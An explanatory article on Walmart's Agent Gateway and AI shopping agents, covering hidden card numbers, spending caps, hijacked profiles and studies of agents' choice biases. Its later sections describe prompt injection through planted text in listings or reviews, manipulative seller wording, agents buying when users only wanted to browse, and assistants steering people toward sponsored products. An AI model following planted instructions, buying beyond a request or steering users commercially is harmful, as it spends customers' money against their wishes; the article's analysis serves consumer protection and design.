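When an agent orders a $38 bag of dog food through the Gateway, Walmart charges a card the customer has already saved with it, so the agent never handles the card number. Radar Digital's *Walmart announces Agent Gateway for shopping with AI* (2026) also reports a rule against changing the payment method, which stops the agent from switching to another card.

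### One payment, step by step

Walmart hasn't published the exact sequence, but a payment probably goes like this:

1. The agent sends Walmart an order for one bag, along with the credential that identifies its profile.
2. Walmart checks that the customer hasn't revoked the agent's access and compares the $38 with the profile's settings. If order approval is on, Walmart waits for the customer to confirm.
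3. Walmart asks the customer's bank for $38 through the card network. The bank checks that the card is valid, that there is enough money or credit, and that the payment doesn't look like fraud.
4. Walmart sends the agent a confirmation with an order number, the total and a delivery date. It might include the last four digits of the card, which aren't enough to buy anything.

Walmart can refuse the payment at step 2 and the bank can refuse it at step 3. Neither check depends on the agent behaving well. According to *AI Agents Payment Authority Pushed by Walmart and Banks* (Cross, 2026), companies are putting hard caps in the payment system rather than in the agent's instructions. An agent told to stay under $100 may lose track of the instruction during a long task, or read something that convinces it to make an exception, but Walmart's computers would still refuse a $140 payment if the cap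 were $100.

Walmart may not keep the card number either. Large retailers often store a payment token instead, a substitute that works only under set conditions, such as at one shop or for one amount. A thief who stole a token that works only at Walmart couldn't use it at Target. The agent receives neither the number nor the token.

Walmart already kept card details away from ChatGPT before it announced the Gateway. An earlier Walmart app in ChatGPT sent shoppers to Walmart's own pages to link their account and pay, according to the trade news site Grocery Dive. The app appeared as OpenAI was moving away from Instant Checkout, which it retired in March 2026. With the Gateway, the agent can place the order while Walmart keeps the card details.

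### How a card number leaks from an agent

An agent that fills in an ordinary checkout form usually needs the card number in its working text, which is everything the AI model reads as it works, including the customer's messages, web pages and its own notes. The number can then spread in several ways.

The agent's maker may keep logs of conversations to find faults, and employees or outside contractors may be able to read them. The agent may save the card number in its notes so that it doesn't have to ask again. It may also type the number into the wrong website, such as a fake shop. If criminals break into the maker's systems, they could get the card numbers of thousands of customers.

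Mercury, a company that provides accounts and cards to businesses, offers a card whose details an agent can read. Mercury's *Agent cards* explains that the company protects the number, expiry date and security code only until the agent asks for them. After that, the details sit wherever the agent runs, including on the AI company's platform.

A thief with all three details can try them at any online shop that accepts the card. Some shops also ask for a billing address or a code from the bank, but a thief can look for one that doesn't. The number keeps working until the card expires or the bank cancels it, which could be years after the agent bought the trainers. The customer may never find out where the number leaked.

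Walmart's design removes this risk from purchases through the Gateway because the agent never receives the card number. The benefit is smaller for people who used to give their agent a Walmart password. Online shops normally show only the last four digits of a stored card, so an agent signed in as the customer could spend with the card but probably couldn't read its number. Customers who would otherwise have typed their card details into a chat benefit most.

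Walmart's rule also can't remove a card number that the agent already has. If someone pasted their card details into an earlier conversation to buy train tickets, those details may still be in the agent's history.

### A leaked card number and a hijacked profile

When an Agent Profile is hijacked, by contrast, someone gains control of what the agent buys, perhaps through prompt injection (instructions planted in text the agent reads) or by copying the agent's credential. They can then place orders that Walmart charges to the stored card.

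| | Leaked card number | Hijacked Agent Profile |
|---|---|---|
| Who can spend | Anyone with a copy of the details | Whoever controls the agent or has its credential |
| Where | Any shop that accepts the card | Walmart and Sam's Club |
| How much | Up to the available credit or balance, unless the bank steps in | Nothing without the customer's approval if order approval is on; otherwise it depends on the cap |
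| On what | Anything those shops sell | Anything Walmart lets agents buy |
| How to stop it | The bank cancels the card and issues a new number | The customer deletes the profile and keeps the card |

Suppose a card has $6,000 of available credit and the customer has given the agent a $100 cap. A thief with the card number could spend up to $6,000 in any number of shops. Someone who hijacked the profile could spend up to $100 if the cap covers the whole month. If the cap applies to each order, they could spend the full $6,000 in 60 orders, though Walmart or the bank might well stop them before then.

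The bank is more likely to notice misuse of a leaked card elsewhere than an unwanted order at Walmart. Banks look for payments that don't fit a customer's habits, and $900 at a foreign electronics shop may stand out. If the customer shops at Walmart every week, another $85 there looks ordinary. The bank usually sees the shop and the amount but not the goods, so Walmart is better placed to notice when a family that buys nappies and pasta orders four pairs of headphones.

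A hijacked profile is easier to shut down than a leaked card number. Deleting the profile affects only that agent, while replacing a card means waiting for the new one and updating the details with companies such as the electricity supplier and the gym. A customer who responds to strange Walmart orders by replacing the card may not stop the hijacked agent from spending, because card networks often pass the new number to shops that have the old one on file so that regular payments don't fail. Deleting the profile also doesn't stop someone from using a card number that has leaked elsewhere.

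If an agent is hijacked, hiding the card number limits the direct loss to purchases at Walmart, but the agent can still place orders. Similarly, a child in a hotel room can order $80 of room service without ever seeing the card a parent left at reception.

### Delivery addresses and gift cards

A hijacked profile isn't worth much to a thief if every order goes to the customer's home. A thief who orders headphones causes the customer some trouble, but the customer can send them back and the thief has nothing to sell. The profile is worth more if the agent can ship to a new address, because the thief can then receive the headphones.

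It is unclear whether Walmart lets agents change the delivery address. Reports of its rules mention a ban on changing payment methods, but no similar ban for addresses. The general rule against acting beyond what the shopper intends would cover sending a parcel to a thief, but Walmart can't easily tell a thief's address from a friend's. The four actions that 虎嗅网 listed for approved agents don't include adding an address, although placing an order might involve choosing one.

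People send presents, so Walmart has a good reason to let agents choose between delivery addresses. It could limit them to addresses already saved in the account and require the customer to add any new one in Walmart's own app. A hijacker could then send purchases only to those saved addresses, and wouldn't gain anything by doing so.

Retailers can also let an agent place orders without letting it read addresses. Mastercard's *Level 3 Agentic Commerce*, a guide for retailers, lists example permissions for shopping agents. It rates completing a purchase as high risk and puts access to saved addresses and preferences under a separate, medium-risk permission. A shop that followed this example could let an agent order dog food for delivery to "home" without showing it the street address.

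Hiding the card number may also stop an agent from sending goods to a new address without the customer's involvement. Some online shops ask customers to re-enter their card details before shipping to a new address, and an agent without the number would have to go back to the customer. It isn't known whether Walmart applies such a check to Gateway orders.

Gift cards are a bigger risk than physical goods such as headphones because Walmart can send them by email. A thief doesn't need a delivery address and can spend the code within minutes. Walmart also sells gift cards for other companies. If an agent could buy those, it would weaken the main benefit of the design, because a thief could use a payment at Walmart to buy things elsewhere.

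None of the reports on Agent Profiles mentions gift cards. Walmart could easily stop agents from buying them, or require the customer's approval for every gift card, even under the spending cap. Few customers would mind approving these purchases, since people don't buy gift cards every week.

A thief could also make money as a seller, without obtaining goods or gift cards. MediaPost's *Walmart Defines Agent Shopping In Move Toward AI-Driven Retail* (2026) reports that agents can shop on Walmart's marketplace, where other businesses sell. A dishonest seller could list a worthless phone case for $95 and get a hijacked agent to buy it. The case would go to the customer's real address, and the seller would get the money unless Walmart withheld it. The customer could ask for a refund, but many people might not notice one extra $95 order until the seller had gone.

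Customers can check some of this themselves. With order approval on, they can ask the agent to put a $10 gift card in the basket, or to send a bag of dog food to a friend's address that isn't saved in the account. If a request for approval arrives, Walmart probably allows that kind of order, and the customer can decline it. A refusal by the agent is harder to interpret, because it may come from a rule set by the agent's maker, which another agent might not have.

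### Other ways for an agent to pay

Other companies let an agent pay at many shops, so they can't rely on one retailer to hold the card and check the order. They differ in who holds the card details, what they give the agent and who enforces the spending limit.

Stripe, a payments company, gives the agent a means of payment that is nearly useless to anyone else. Hill's *Giving agents the ability to pay* describes how this works in Link, Stripe's digital wallet. The customer connects the agent to Link through OAuth, the same kind of sign-in that Walmart appears to use. To buy a $60 jumper, for example, the agent sends Link a request that explains the purchase. The customer approves the request in Link, which then gives the agent either a single-use card number or a payment token. Link can restrict either to a particular amount, currency and shop.

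If the agent's maker logs the one-time number, anyone who finds it after the purchase can't use it. A thief who got it earlier would have to use it before the agent did, and the limits on amount and shop would still apply. The agent can type a one-time number into an ordinary checkout form, whereas a token works only at shops whose systems accept it.

This protection was inconvenient at first, because customers had to approve every request when Stripe launched the wallet. Stripe said it planned to let people set spending limits and choose when an agent could act without asking. Until it does, Link customers have to keep reading the requests, just as Walmart customers do with order approval on.

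Mercury instead gives the agent the full card details and limits the damage with a daily, weekly or monthly spending cap on the card. Only a person can raise the cap or unfreeze the card, and only in Mercury's app. An agent can create ordinary virtual cards without being able to read their numbers, but it can't create the agent cards whose numbers it can read. An agent that went wrong therefore couldn't make itself 20 new cards and spend with all of them.

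Mercury says its cards work anywhere online that accepts Mastercard. If a card with a $500 monthly limit leaks, a thief can spend up to $500 in a month at any of those shops. Walmart's design limits the loss to one retailer, but the total may not be capped, since the cap may apply to each order. Mercury offers agent cards only to businesses, so a family couldn't use one for groceries.

Visa's arrangement with OpenAI is broader than Walmart's. *Visa thinks it’s a great idea for AI agents to shop* (Ortutay and Sweet, 2026) reported in June that users would be able to link a Visa card to ChatGPT and have it buy from potentially any shop that accepts Visa. Jack Forestell, Visa's chief product and strategy officer, gave the example of a customer asking for wireless headphones under $150 and ChatGPT finding and buying a pair. Visa promised spending limits, approval steps and lists of approved shops.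 It expected people to approve most purchases at first, but Forestell imagined an agent asking after a thousand of them, "Do you want me to just not check?"

A shop that has no account for the customer also needs to know whether it is dealing with a genuine agent. Visa's *trusted agent protocol specifications* describe a method in which the agent digitally signs its request with a secret key. The shop rebuilds the signed text from the details of the request and checks the signature with the matching public key. The check fails if someone changed a signed part of the request in transit, or if the sender didn't have the secret key.

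The signature shows which agent sent the order, but not that the customer wanted it. A hijacked agent would sign an order for four pairs of headphones just as it signs one for dog food. Mastercard's plans partly address this. Its framework gives shops information on what the customer intended, including the contents of the basket, a spending limit and how long the permission lasts, according to the payments magazine Digital Transactions. A shop could then refuse headphones when the customer had agreed only to dog food, even if they cost less than the limit, which Walmart's cap can't do.

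That works only if the record of what the customer wanted is right. A hijacked agent that writes the record itself may list headphones there too. The record is much more useful when the customer confirms it in a separate app, as they do with a request in Link.

Walmart is also connected to one of these wider systems through OnePay, its financial services business. EMARKETER's *Walmart’s OnePay integrates with Google’s agentic protocol* reports that OnePay has adopted Google's Agent Payments Protocol (AP2), a set of rules for payments by agents. OnePay will supply the means of payment and help Google's agents set a customer's spending limits, where they can shop and whether they can reuse a payment method. The agents will have safe access to bank accounts and digital wallets as well as cards.

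OnePay will offer agents loans that customers repay in instalments with interest, which could make a spending limit harder to interpret. A $600 television might cost $55 a month, and a system that counted only the first payment would allow the purchase under a $100 limit. EMARKETER doesn't explain how OnePay would count such a purchase. Reports on Agent Profiles don't mention OnePay or AP2, so OnePay's controls may not apply to what Muse buys at Walmart.

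| Arrangement | Who holds the card details | What the agent gets | Who enforces the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Walmart Agent Profiles | Walmart | Permission to order | Walmart |
| Link's wallet for agents | Link | A one-time card or a token, after the customer approves | Link |
| Mercury agent cards | Mercury, then also the agent | The card number, expiry date and security code | Mercury |
| Visa in ChatGPT | Probably Visa and the bank | Probably a token | Visa, probably with the bank |
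| OnePay with AP2 | OnePay | Access to a payment method through OnePay | Probably OnePay |

For someone who shops with an agent only at Walmart, the Agent Profile exposes the least, because the agent never receives anything it could use to pay elsewhere. Link's one-time cards expose almost as little and work in far more shops. Mercury's cards suit a business that can accept losing the full amount of the card's limit and needs its agent to pay on websites that take only ordinary card numbers.

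### Adding a second cap

A customer can combine Walmart's hidden card number with a limit that Walmart doesn't control. Some banks and card services offer virtual cards, which are extra card numbers that draw on the customer's main account and can each have a limit. If the customer saves a virtual card at Walmart, Walmart checks each order against its spending cap, and the bank or card service checks the payment against the card's limit.

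A spending limit on the stored card helps most if Walmart's cap applies to each order. Under such a cap, the faulty agent that places five $99 orders a day could spend $3,465 in a week. If the card had a limit of $200 a month, the bank would accept the first two orders, which total $198, and refuse the third. If the week ran into a new month, the agent could spend at most $396.

The bank's limit also covers the combined spending of every agent that uses the card, whereas Walmart's caps apply to each agent separately. If Muse and ChatGPT both used a virtual card with a $200 limit, they would share that $200. The limit would still hold if Walmart's systems miscounted an agent's spending, because the bank keeps its own count.

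The idea is gaining support in the payments industry. Cross reports that in October 2026 FIS, which processes payments for banks, called for special virtual cards for agents, with spending limits, lists of permitted shops and automatic expiry. A customer whose bank offers such a list could restrict the stored card to Walmart, which would make the number almost useless to a thief even if it leaked from Walmart's systems.

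There are a few practical problems:

- The customer's own shopping may use up the limit. Walmart hasn't explained whether each profile can have its own card or whether all orders go to the account's default card. A customer with several cards on file should check which one Walmart charged for the agent's first order.
- Walmart may temporarily reserve more than the total of a grocery order, to allow for substitutions and for food it sells by weight. A $190 basket might not fit under a $200 limit.
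- A card that works only once is a poor choice for a stored card. It would fail on the next order, and perhaps on the same order if Walmart charged for two parcels separately.
- Refunds normally go back to the card that paid, so it is better to keep a virtual card open until the customer has finished returning things.

If a bank doesn't offer virtual cards with limits, a prepaid card holding $200 limits spending similarly, as long as the customer turns off automatic top-ups. A debit card linked to the household's main account is a worse choice because several bad orders could use up the rent money.

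The second cap works only if the agent can't raise it. Cross reports that JPMorgan Chase, Citigroup, Bank of America and Charles Schwab stop outside agents from moving customers' money, and that Schwab blocks at least ten unauthorised agent logins a week. But a bank that blocks transfers may still let an agent change a card's limit. The reasons for keeping a Walmart password from a shopping agent therefore also apply to a bank password.

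Neither Walmart's cap nor a virtual card saved at Walmart limits what an agent buys elsewhere with another card. A customer might link an ordinary Visa card to ChatGPT as well as giving it a $100 cap at Walmart. If ChatGPT misunderstood a request, it could spend $400 on headphones at another retailer, where Walmart has no part in the payment. An agent with its own card might also bypass its Walmart profile by checking out as a guest on Walmart's website, if Walmart allowed it.

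Someone who uses an agent in several shops therefore needs a limit that applies across all of them. The simplest way is to give the agent a single card with a low monthly limit, save that card at Walmart and use it for the agent's purchases everywhere else. The bank is then the one company that sees every payment and can refuse it. It is safer to give the other shops the card through a wallet such as Link where possible, because a number that the agent types into a form can still leak, and a thief could then use up the month's limit.

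## How an agent can buy the wrong thing within its limits

A low card limit caps how much an agent can lose at any shop, but it doesn't stop the agent from buying the wrong product. Suppose a customer with a $50 spending cap asks for a kettle to use on a gas stove and expects to pay about $30. Walmart can check whether the order exceeds $50, but it can't tell from the total whether the kettle works on a gas stove, whether a similar one cost less, or why the agent picked it.

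An order like this can go wrong for four reasons:

- The agent misreads the request. It overlooks the word "stove" and buys an electric kettle.
- The agent chooses badly. It understands the request but picks a $48 kettle over a similar one for $30.
- A seller's wording sways the agent. The listing calls the kettle a favourite of professional chefs, and the agent gives this too much weight.
- Hidden text redirects the agent. Someone has planted text that makes it buy a particular kettle, whatever the customer wanted.

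It helps to know which of these happened, because a clearer request can prevent a misreading but does nothing about planted text.

### Misreading the request

Agents are good at following simple, explicit instructions. Allouah, Besbes and colleagues (2025) tested this in a mock online shop in *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?*. They told AI models to stay within a budget or to buy a particular colour or brand, and ran each task 50 times in each product category. The newest models they tried, including Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4.1, made almost no mistakes. Companies have since released much stronger models, so agents should rarely buy a blue kettle when the customer asked for a red one.

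It is harder to account for details the customer leaves out. Someone may not mention that the stove is gas, since everyone in the house knows it. *A Cue's Hidden Price* (2026) cites a benchmark built from 31,865 real shopping sessions, in which models working from a prompt alone were poor at predicting what shoppers would do next. Walmart can use past orders to find a customer's usual milk, but few people buy kettles often enough for past orders to help choose one.

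An agent may also buy when the customer only wanted to look. In *LLM Agent Meets Agentic AI* (2025), AI agents played customers using Rufus, Amazon's shopping assistant. They put a product in the basket in 76 of the 80 sessions where they were free to buy nothing. Adding a product to a basket isn't the same as paying for it, and an agent playing a customer may behave differently from one working for a customer. Still, if someone with a spending cap asks an agent to "see if there are any good deals on kettles", the agent might buy one. It's safer to add that the agent shouldn't order anything yet.

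### Choosing among eight products

The main experiment by Allouah and colleagues tested what agents choose when asked only for a good product for a typical person. The mock shop displayed eight real Amazon listings, in two rows of four, for each of eight categories ranging from toothpaste to washing machines.

For each category, the researchers generated 500 versions of the page. They shuffled the products and randomly changed their prices, ratings, review counts and labels, such as "Sponsored" or "Overall Pick." Because the changes were random, the researchers could separate the effect of a label or position from the effect of the product's quality.

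Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash all preferred products that were cheaper, better rated and more often reviewed, as a sensible shopper would. But the labels also had a large effect. For a product that a model would normally pick 10% of the time, the table shows how often the model would pick it after a single change.

| Change to the product | Claude Sonnet 4 | GPT-4.1 | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
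|---|---|---|---|
| "Sponsored" label | 8.9% | 8.0% | 7.9% |
| "Overall Pick" label | 24.3% | 19.9% | 42.6% |
| Rating 0.1 stars higher | 15.4% | 20.3% | 16.0% |

A product's position also affected the agents' choices. If all eight products were identical, an unbiased agent would choose from the top row half the time. The researchers' estimates imply that Claude Sonnet 4 would do so about 77% of the time, GPT-4.1 about 74% and Gemini 2.5 Flash about 59%. *Vertical tacit collusion in AI-mediated markets* (2026) gives 77% for all three models, but that figure seems to apply only to Claude.

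The estimates come from a standard model of choice, which gives each product j a score U and sets the chance of choosing it at

P(j) = exp(U_j) / Σ exp(U_k),

where the sum covers all eight products. This makes it possible to put a price on a label. For GPT-4.1, the "Overall Pick" label adds 0.802 to the score, and a higher price subtracts 1.612 times the logarithm of the price increase, expressed as a ratio. The two cancel out when that logarithm is 0.802 / 1.612, or about 0.5, which means a price about 65% higher.

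If kettles worked like the products in the experiment, GPT-4.1 would be as likely to pick a $49 kettle with the label as the same kettle at $30 without it. The $49 kettle would just fit under a $50 cap. That price increase is about 63%, and the equivalent is 92% for Claude Sonnet 4 and 138% for Gemini 2.5 Flash. These figures are rough because a jump from $30 to $49 is large, and the researchers kept their price changes small enough not to alter the choice drastically.

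Other mistakes are less serious. When otherwise identical products differed slightly in price, GPT-4.1 failed to choose the cheapest about 9% of the time. When one product was rated 0.1 stars higher than the rest, Claude Sonnet 4 failed to choose it in 28.7% of trials. Both models made fewer errors when the differences were bigger, so an agent that makes this kind of mistake will usually buy something nearly as good.

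A customer can correct some of this in the request, for example by asking for the cheapest decent kettle. Telling the models to ignore position made little difference, but telling them to prioritise price as well made them much more sensitive to price and reduced the influence of the "Overall Pick" label.

An agent's habits can also change when its maker updates the model. When Google replaced a preview version of Gemini 2.5 Flash with the official release, the model switched from favouring the bottom row to favouring the top. After an update, six good orders are weaker evidence that the seventh will be good.

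### Too many offers

In real markets, an agent may have far more than eight products to consider. *Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025), by researchers at Microsoft and Arizona State University, describes a larger simulation in which AI agents for customers dealt with AI agents for businesses. The markets had up to 100 customers and 300 businesses, either restaurants or contractors. Each customer's agent searched for businesses, asked them questions, received offers and paid for one.

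The researchers scored each purchase as

U = V × F − P,

where P is the price, V is what the right purchase is worth to the customer, and F is 1 if the purchase meets every requirement and 0 if it doesn't. They set V at twice the average price. By this measure, a suitable $30 kettle leaves the customer $30 better off, while an unsuitable one leaves them $30 worse off, even though both cost the same. A $50 cap limits the loss to $50 but doesn't make it any less likely.

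GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash came close to the best possible result when the researchers gave them the three best matches. The agents did worse when they had to search for themselves, and worse still when they got more search results. With 100 results instead of three, the total benefit to customers fell by 4.3% with GPT-4o, 44% with GPT-5 and 65.4% with Claude Sonnet 4. The GPT-5 figure may be unfair because the researchers ran that model with minimal reasoning.

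All the models also tended to accept the first offer they received, so replying quickly gave businesses a 10- to 30-fold advantage over offering better quality.

The bias towards first offers may matter less at Walmart, because Muse gets a list of products from Walmart and doesn't wait for rival sellers to reply. The findings on search matter more. A short, accurate list could help Muse choose well, but the customer would then depend on whoever draws it up.

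### When a seller's wording sways the agent

Sellers have always written product descriptions to attract buyers, and they can now write them to attract AI agents. Allouah and colleagues tested this by having an AI model rewrite the description of one of eight products. They gave the model data on how often a shopping agent had bought each product and told it not to invent features. They ran 200 trials with the old description and repeated them with the new one, changing nothing else.

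The rewritten product's share of purchases rose by an average of 2.7 percentage points with Claude Sonnet 4 as the shopper, 5.6 with GPT-4.1 and 4.8 with Gemini 2.5 Flash. In three-quarters of the cases the new wording had no clear effect, but one phone case gained 23.6 points with Gemini, and one brand of toilet paper gained 15.4 with Claude.

Better wording in a listing can help the customer. If a seller adds that a kettle works on gas stoves, an agent looking for one that does should become more likely to buy it. Wording becomes a problem when it affects the agent's choice more than the product itself does, or when it's false.

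An agent often can't tell that a description is false, however carefully it reads. *Strategic Exploitation in LLM Agent Markets* (2026) simulates a market where sellers can advertise high quality and deliver low quality. The buying agents discover the true quality only after paying, so they have to rely on the seller's ratings. Customers on Walmart's marketplace and their agents are in much the same position.

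### When hidden text redirects the agent

Prompt injection is the planting of instructions in text that an agent reads. It works because an AI model processes the customer's request and the product information as one stream of text, and can't always distinguish the customer's instructions from the rest. The planted text could be in a product listing, a customer review or another website the agent consults.

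Sales talk gives the agent a reason to prefer a product, which it can weigh against other reasons, while planted text is meant to replace the customer's instructions. An agent that is excellent at judging products could still follow planted instructions, because to resist them it has to recognise that they didn't come from the customer.

Bansal and colleagues tested weaker and stronger forms of prompt injection in their simulated market, along with fake credentials, invented popularity and scare stories about competitors. They report vulnerabilities across the models they tested, which date from 2025. Newer models may resist better, but a customer can't easily measure how well Muse resists.

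The Gateway could reduce the risk. Walmart sends the agent product data instead of whole web pages, and could screen that data for planted instructions first, though it's unclear whether it does. Walmart can't screen what the agent reads elsewhere. If Muse looks up kettle reviews on another website before ordering, planted text there could affect what it buys at Walmart.

A spending cap limits what one customer can lose this way, but a dishonest seller who diverted one $31 order from each of 1,000 customers would take $31,000. A system that checks only the amount would not flag any of these orders.

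### What has changed in 2026

The models in the 2025 experiments are now several generations old, so the exact percentages shouldn't be applied to Muse or today's ChatGPT. But the underlying problem remains. *A Cue's Hidden Price*, from October 2026, treats outsiders' ability to steer agents' choices as well documented. It cites ABxLab, a test system in which researchers changed prices, ratings, product order and short persuasive messages, and found large, predictable shifts in what several models chose.

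More recent work tries to measure these influences and find ways to reduce them. *A Cue's Hidden Price* tests a persuasive phrase against a price difference between two products, looking for the difference at which the agent picks both equally often. That difference is the phrase's value in money. If "trusted by professionals" were worth $6 on a $30 kettle, a seller could add the phrase and charge $36, and agents would pick that kettle as often as an identical one at $30 without the phrase.

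*Source Preference in the Wild* (2026) tests agents in more realistic conditions, where they search the web themselves instead of choosing from a list that researchers prepared. The agents still favour items from some sources over others, so they might pass over the one that fits the request. A shopping agent, for example, could buy from a familiar brand when an unknown one is just as good and cheaper. However, a preference for established sellers also offers some protection against dishonest new ones.

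Even so, the experiments differ greatly from the apps people use. *If I Had to Buy Just ONE* (2026), an audit of AI product recommendations, points out that most studies send questions written by researchers straight to the model. Muse adds its own instructions, search tools and knowledge of the user, any of which could make its choices better or worse than those of the model alone.

AI shopping assistants can also influence what people choose. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (2026), participants chose an e-book from a real catalogue, some with the help of an AI shopping assistant. *Selective Elicitation as a Commercial Influence Channel* (2026) summarises two such experiments by Salvi and colleagues, with 2,012 participants. People chose randomly selected "sponsored" books much more often when the assistant promoted them than when a search page placed them prominently.

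This matters for order approval because the agent that chose the kettle may also explain why it's a good choice. But the evidence of harm is weaker. When the researchers let participants keep the book or take $1 instead, those the assistant had persuaded were not significantly less likely to keep it. The assistant may have steered them towards books they were happy with, though offering $1 is a crude test of that.

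*Selective Elicitation* examines how an agent can influence shoppers more subtly, through its choice of questions. It uses only simulated shoppers, so it doesn't show that this works on people. But it might, since someone who would have been happy to spend $30 may answer "$50" when an agent asks, "What's your maximum budget?"

### How far the mock shop resembles the Gateway

The mock shop was a web page, while the Gateway sends data directly to agents. Allouah and colleagues also repeated their experiment without the page, giving the models a text-only ranked list of products. This is probably close to what an agent gets from Walmart.

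The biases remained. Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4.1 favoured the first product on the list, and Gemini 2.5 Flash favoured the third. All three still strongly favoured products labelled "Overall Pick" and penalised sponsored ones. As before, telling them to ignore the order made little difference. So a direct connection won't solve the problem, because trouble reading web pages isn't the only cause.

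In other ways the mock shop is a poor guide to the Gateway:

- The request was vague. Customers will often give Muse a budget or a brand, which leaves less room for bias.
- The products were in random order. Walmart presumably tries to put suitable products first, so an agent that favours the top of the list may often be right.
- There were no separate product pages. A real agent may be able to check the details of a kettle before buying it.
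- The agent chose alone. Walmart matches products to the request that Muse passes on and, Сизов reports, also helps to fill the basket.

The last difference makes errors harder to trace. If the wrong kettle ends up in the basket, Muse may have misinterpreted the customer's request, or Walmart's software may have misinterpreted Muse's request, and the customer can't tell which happened by looking at the basket.

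### The store's list

Walmart influences the purchase before the agent chooses. If Walmart sends Muse ten kettles and leaves out the best one, Muse can't choose it, however good its judgement. Manic noted that neither shoppers nor sellers can see how Walmart ranks products for agents.

Walmart has some reason to rank products fairly. A customer whose agent keeps buying poor kettles may use it to shop elsewhere, and Muse also works with the grocery delivery company Instacart. But Walmart earns more when people buy more products or ones with higher profit margins, and an agent that tends to choose products near the top of a list makes the order of that list valuable.

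*AI shopping agent drives 40% larger baskets, Walmart reveals* (Best, 2026) reports Walmart's claim that use of Sparky, its own AI assistant, has led to baskets 40% larger. Muse finds products through Sparky, so the figure is relevant to people who shop with Muse. But it doesn't prove that Sparky pushes people to spend more. People with long shopping lists may be more likely to use an assistant, and a bigger basket may just mean that they found everything in one go.

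It also isn't known whether the Gateway's results include paid placements or how Walmart marks them. In the mock shop, the models were less likely to choose products labelled as sponsored, but an agent can discount those products only if it receives the label. If Walmart moved a paid listing to the top without labelling it, the agent might favour it for its position.

A customer can roughly check the agent's offers by typing the same request into Walmart's website and comparing the results. If the agent's cheapest kettle costs $44 and the website has several good ones for $30, something has gone wrong. But the comparison won't identify the cause, because Muse may have received the listings for the cheaper kettles and rejected them.

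### The same prices for agents and people

In September 2026, Dina (2026), in *Walmart rules out personalised pricing, including by its AI assistant*, reported Walmart's promise not to charge different people different prices. Fortune's *Walmart CEO says that the retail giant and its AI shopping assistant* (2026) reports the chief executive saying that neither Walmart nor its assistant uses personal information to set prices. Walmart made the statement while it was installing digital price labels in its shops. In October, it extended the promise to outside agents, which see the same prices as people.

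Without this promise, Walmart could abuse its knowledge that an agent is shopping. It might guess that nobody will compare prices and charge the agent $34 for a kettle that costs $30 on the website. Customers can check the promise by looking up the item soon after the order, before the price has had time to change.

But the promise covers the price of each product, not which products the agent sees. Walmart could list a $48 kettle first and a $30 kettle twentieth, charge every customer the same price for each, and still keep the promise. Customers who shop through agents could then spend more on kettles than people who browse the website.

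The list can also differ between customers, as it already does when Walmart looks up someone's usual milk. If Walmart did the same with kettles, a customer who usually bought expensive kitchenware might see mostly expensive kettles, and the promise on prices wouldn't prevent it.

### Three wrong kettles

The customer who wanted a stovetop kettle for about $30 could receive any of these under a $50 cap.

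| What the agent orders | Likely cause | Would order approval catch it? |
|---|---|---|
| An electric kettle for $32 | The agent misread the request | Probably |
| A stovetop kettle for $48, when a similar one cost $30 | The agent chose badly, or Walmart ranked the cheaper one too low | Perhaps |
| A badly made stovetop kettle for $31 from an unknown seller | The seller's wording or hidden text | Probably not |

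The electric kettle is the easiest mistake to catch. A customer who still reads requests after approving dozens of good ones should notice a power cord in the photo or the word "electric" in the product's name. The price wouldn't help them catch it, since $32 is about what they expected to pay.

A customer who expected to pay $30 for a kettle may ask why this one costs $48, but someone who doesn't know what kettles cost probably won't. The approval request doesn't normally include the products the agent rejected. The customer can ask the agent for the three cheapest alternatives, but the answer will still depend on what Walmart sent the agent.

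The badly made kettle looks right because it's the right type at the right price, and its description may be excellent. The seller's name is the best clue. A customer could look up the seller's ratings before approving the order, but few people will do that for a $31 kettle. If planted text has influenced the agent, its explanation of the choice may also be misleading, so checking the listing on Walmart's website is safer than asking the agent whether the seller is reliable.

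With a spending cap and no order approval, all three kettles would arrive at the door.

### Limits by category, seller or quantity

Walmart could add limits on what an agent buys to its existing spending caps, but it doesn't appear to have done so yet. The EconoTimes and KBY Technologies accounts of Agent Profiles mention no limits by category, seller or quantity.

Such limits would be fairly easy to enforce, because Walmart knows the category, seller and quantity of every item it sells. It wouldn't need to see the customer's conversation with the agent. But the kettles show that each limit would solve only part of the problem:

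- A category limit could restrict the agent to kitchen goods. That would stop it from buying a $40 jacket, but all three kettles would pass.
- A seller limit could restrict the agent to goods that Walmart sells itself. That would stop the badly made kettle, along with the products of many honest marketplace sellers.
- A quantity limit would stop the agent from ordering twelve kettles at $4 each, but not from ordering one bad one.
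- A price limit for a single request would stop the $48 kettle if the customer set it at $35.
- A list of approved products would stop all three, but the customer would have to choose the right kettle before the agent could buy it.

The list of approved products would work well for repeat purchases. A family could let the agent buy one brand of dog food, one washing powder and one type of light bulb, with a limit of two of each per order. Ranking, labels and sellers' wording would hardly matter, because the agent would have nothing to choose. A category limit would suit a family that wants some variety, such as different kinds of pasta each week.

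Walmart has less reason to offer a seller limit, since the limit would cut marketplace sales. It could soften the limit by allowing sellers with long records and good ratings. For new sellers, Walmart could ask the customer to confirm even orders under the cap. Its terms already let it ask for extra approval.

For now, customers can put these limits in the request. "A stovetop kettle for a gas stove, under $35, sold by Walmart, and choose the cheapest with good reviews" addresses most of the problems above. The 2025 experiments suggest that agents reliably follow instructions on budget and brand, and that asking for a low price substantially affects what they choose. But Walmart doesn't enforce these instructions, so they offer little protection against planted text.

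A customer worried about that can choose the kettle on Walmart's website and give the agent its exact name and seller. This leaves the agent few ways to make a mistake, but it means the customer does most of the shopping.

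## Checking the agent's orders, returning goods and switching it off

If an agent with a spending cap orders the wrong kettle, the customer may not find out until it arrives. If the agent shared the customer's login, the customer would then have to work out whether the agent or someone in the household had ordered it. Every order in an Agent Profile belongs to one agent, so the customer could see at once that ChatGPT, not Muse, bought the kettle.

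Separate lists also let the customer judge each agent by its record. If ChatGPT got 19 of its last 20 orders right and Muse got only 12, the customer could keep ChatGPT's cap as it is and continue requiring approval for each Muse purchase.

But duplicates can be easy to miss when the lists are separate. If the agent orders dog food on Tuesday and someone in the family buys the same bag on Wednesday, neither list shows both orders.

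### What the order list leaves out

Walmart's list of each agent's orders probably shows the item, price, date and delivery status, as online order histories normally do. It's less clear whether the list shows if the customer approved an order or the agent placed it under the cap without asking. A customer who finds an unwanted $48 kettle there may not remember which happened. If they approved it, they may need to read requests more carefully; otherwise, they may want a lower cap.

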